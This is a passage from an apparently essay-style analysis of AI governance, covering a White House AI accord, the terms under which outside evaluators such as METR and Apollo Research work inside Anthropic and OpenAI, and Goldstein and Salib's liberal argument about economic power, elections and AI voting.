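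Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord therefore leaves out the two largest cloud companies. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet by that January date too, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

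### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September, when they promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access". The table compares one arrangement at each company. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The details come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

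| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Office space, company hardware, and systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal messaging; OpenAI must join substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved in advance |
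| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; what staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to the promise. At OpenAI, METR will study only the largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Another assessor, Transluce, has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The blogger notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

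The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic's first evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

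Outside reviewers sometimes disagree publicly with the companies they review. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought was too small and coarse to reveal much about overall risk. METR could publish this criticism but had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

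An honest evaluator might tell the towns that the system does what the company wants. The towns would still need to know what the company wants, and to have an alternative if they objected. Neither the accord nor the evaluators' agreements address these needs.

### Liberalism forever

Perhaps the towns need fewer special arrangements than this. In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that markets, governed democratically to correct their failures, are the best institutions for the far future. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw capital accumulating in few hands and predicted a crisis. Instead, wages rose and democracies built welfare states. Standard Oil once had an enormous lead in oil, but the US government broke it up, and it doesn't dominate the world market today.

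One argument for keeping alternatives open is that steady correction usually beats a gamble on good rulers. This doesn't assume that existing institutions will work unchanged. In one example, a small group of well-meaning people seizes power and has a 20% chance of producing a society half as good as the best possible one. On average, the gamble yields 10% of the best possible. A liberal society certain to reach 45% is far better, even though it never reaches half.

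Their case is strong as long as people can still remove their rulers. Whether it still holds if people lose their economic leverage depends on the mechanism.

Goldstein and Salib's argument about public goods holds even if nobody works. It uses *selectorate theory*, a model in which a leader wants to stay in power and spends money to keep his *winning coalition*, the supporters he can't do without. Suppose the valley's leader has 100 million to spend, and could build clinics and roads worth 15,000 to every resident. If he needs 10,001 of 20,000 votes, dividing the money among those supporters would give each only about 10,000, so he does better by building the clinics and roads. If he needs only five people, he can give each of them 20 million instead.

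The baker's vote therefore protects her even if machines bake all the bread, as long as votes decide who rules. But if automated patrols would keep a leader in office after he lost an election, his winning coalition shrinks to the people who command the patrols. Under the same model, he will then pay them and neglect the clinics.

Goldstein and Salib also draw on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson of a struggle between a rich elite and a poor majority. When a revolt looks likely, the rich promise to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because the vote is hard to take back. This no longer works if the poor lose the ability to revolt, because the rich then have no reason to make the promise and less reason to keep it.

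Goldstein and Salib reply that new weapons may make ordinary citizens more dangerous to rulers, and that AI agents with their own goals might demand a share of the wealth. Neither possibility is very reassuring for the baker, because a ruler who feared that she could make a plague might watch her more closely instead of paying her more, and AI agents would presumably bargain for themselves.

Elections also correct mistakes. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge, even if they don't know which policy is best. This still works in the United States. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Elections work less well during a slow drift, because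 life may seem to be going well and voters may see nothing to correct until it is too late.

Goldstein and Salib also dispute the comparison with oil states. They point out that the original theory of the rentier state was about income from abroad that a government could collect with the help of only a few citizens. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still need the cooperation of the owners, who could threaten to stop production. Voters who had lost their jobs would demand a share of the income and could use it to buy AI of their own. If one company owned all the AI, the majority could vote to take it over.

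Owning the machines would help residents, but it wouldn't be enough to give them control. If the valley's machines earned 100 million a year and every resident owned an equal share, the baker would receive 5,000. She and her neighbours would have leverage over the directors only if they could stop the machines, or replace the managers and have a court enforce the decision. Similarly, a vote to take over the company would work only while the police could act without its software. The strongest version of the liberal argument therefore depends on the towns preventing any one supplier from controlling the use of force or essential services.

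Retired people may be the best evidence that a group can keep its share of income after it stops working. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, says American workers pay a good part of their income to the old, mostly because paying is easier than breaking the law or emigrating. He thinks AI systems might support people in the same way if obeying human laws was in their interest. But retired people vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves. One reader replied to Patel that groups that lost all their economic power have rarely or never kept their political power, citing the European aristocracy.

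Goldstein and Salib's challenge is most useful on lock-in. They point out that no institution has ever had the dominance that the technical case for lock-in assumes, and they see no obvious reason why the many groups in a democracy would agree to create one that did. Their argument makes elections, separate branches of government and individual rights more important than any particular technology. It is less reassuring about a coup or a slow drift toward lock-in, since neither needs everyone's agreement.

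Goldstein and Salib recognise that the institutions they propose would create a danger. If AI systems could vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could produce the most voters. In the valley, 40,000 AI voters could outvote all 20,000 residents by two to one, a large enough majority to change many constitutions. They suggest excluding AIs that simply do what their owners want, or capping the AIs' total share of the vote, and they think such rules would probably have to be part of the constitution. The towns would have to adopt the rules before AIs could vote, because afterwards the AI voters could block them.
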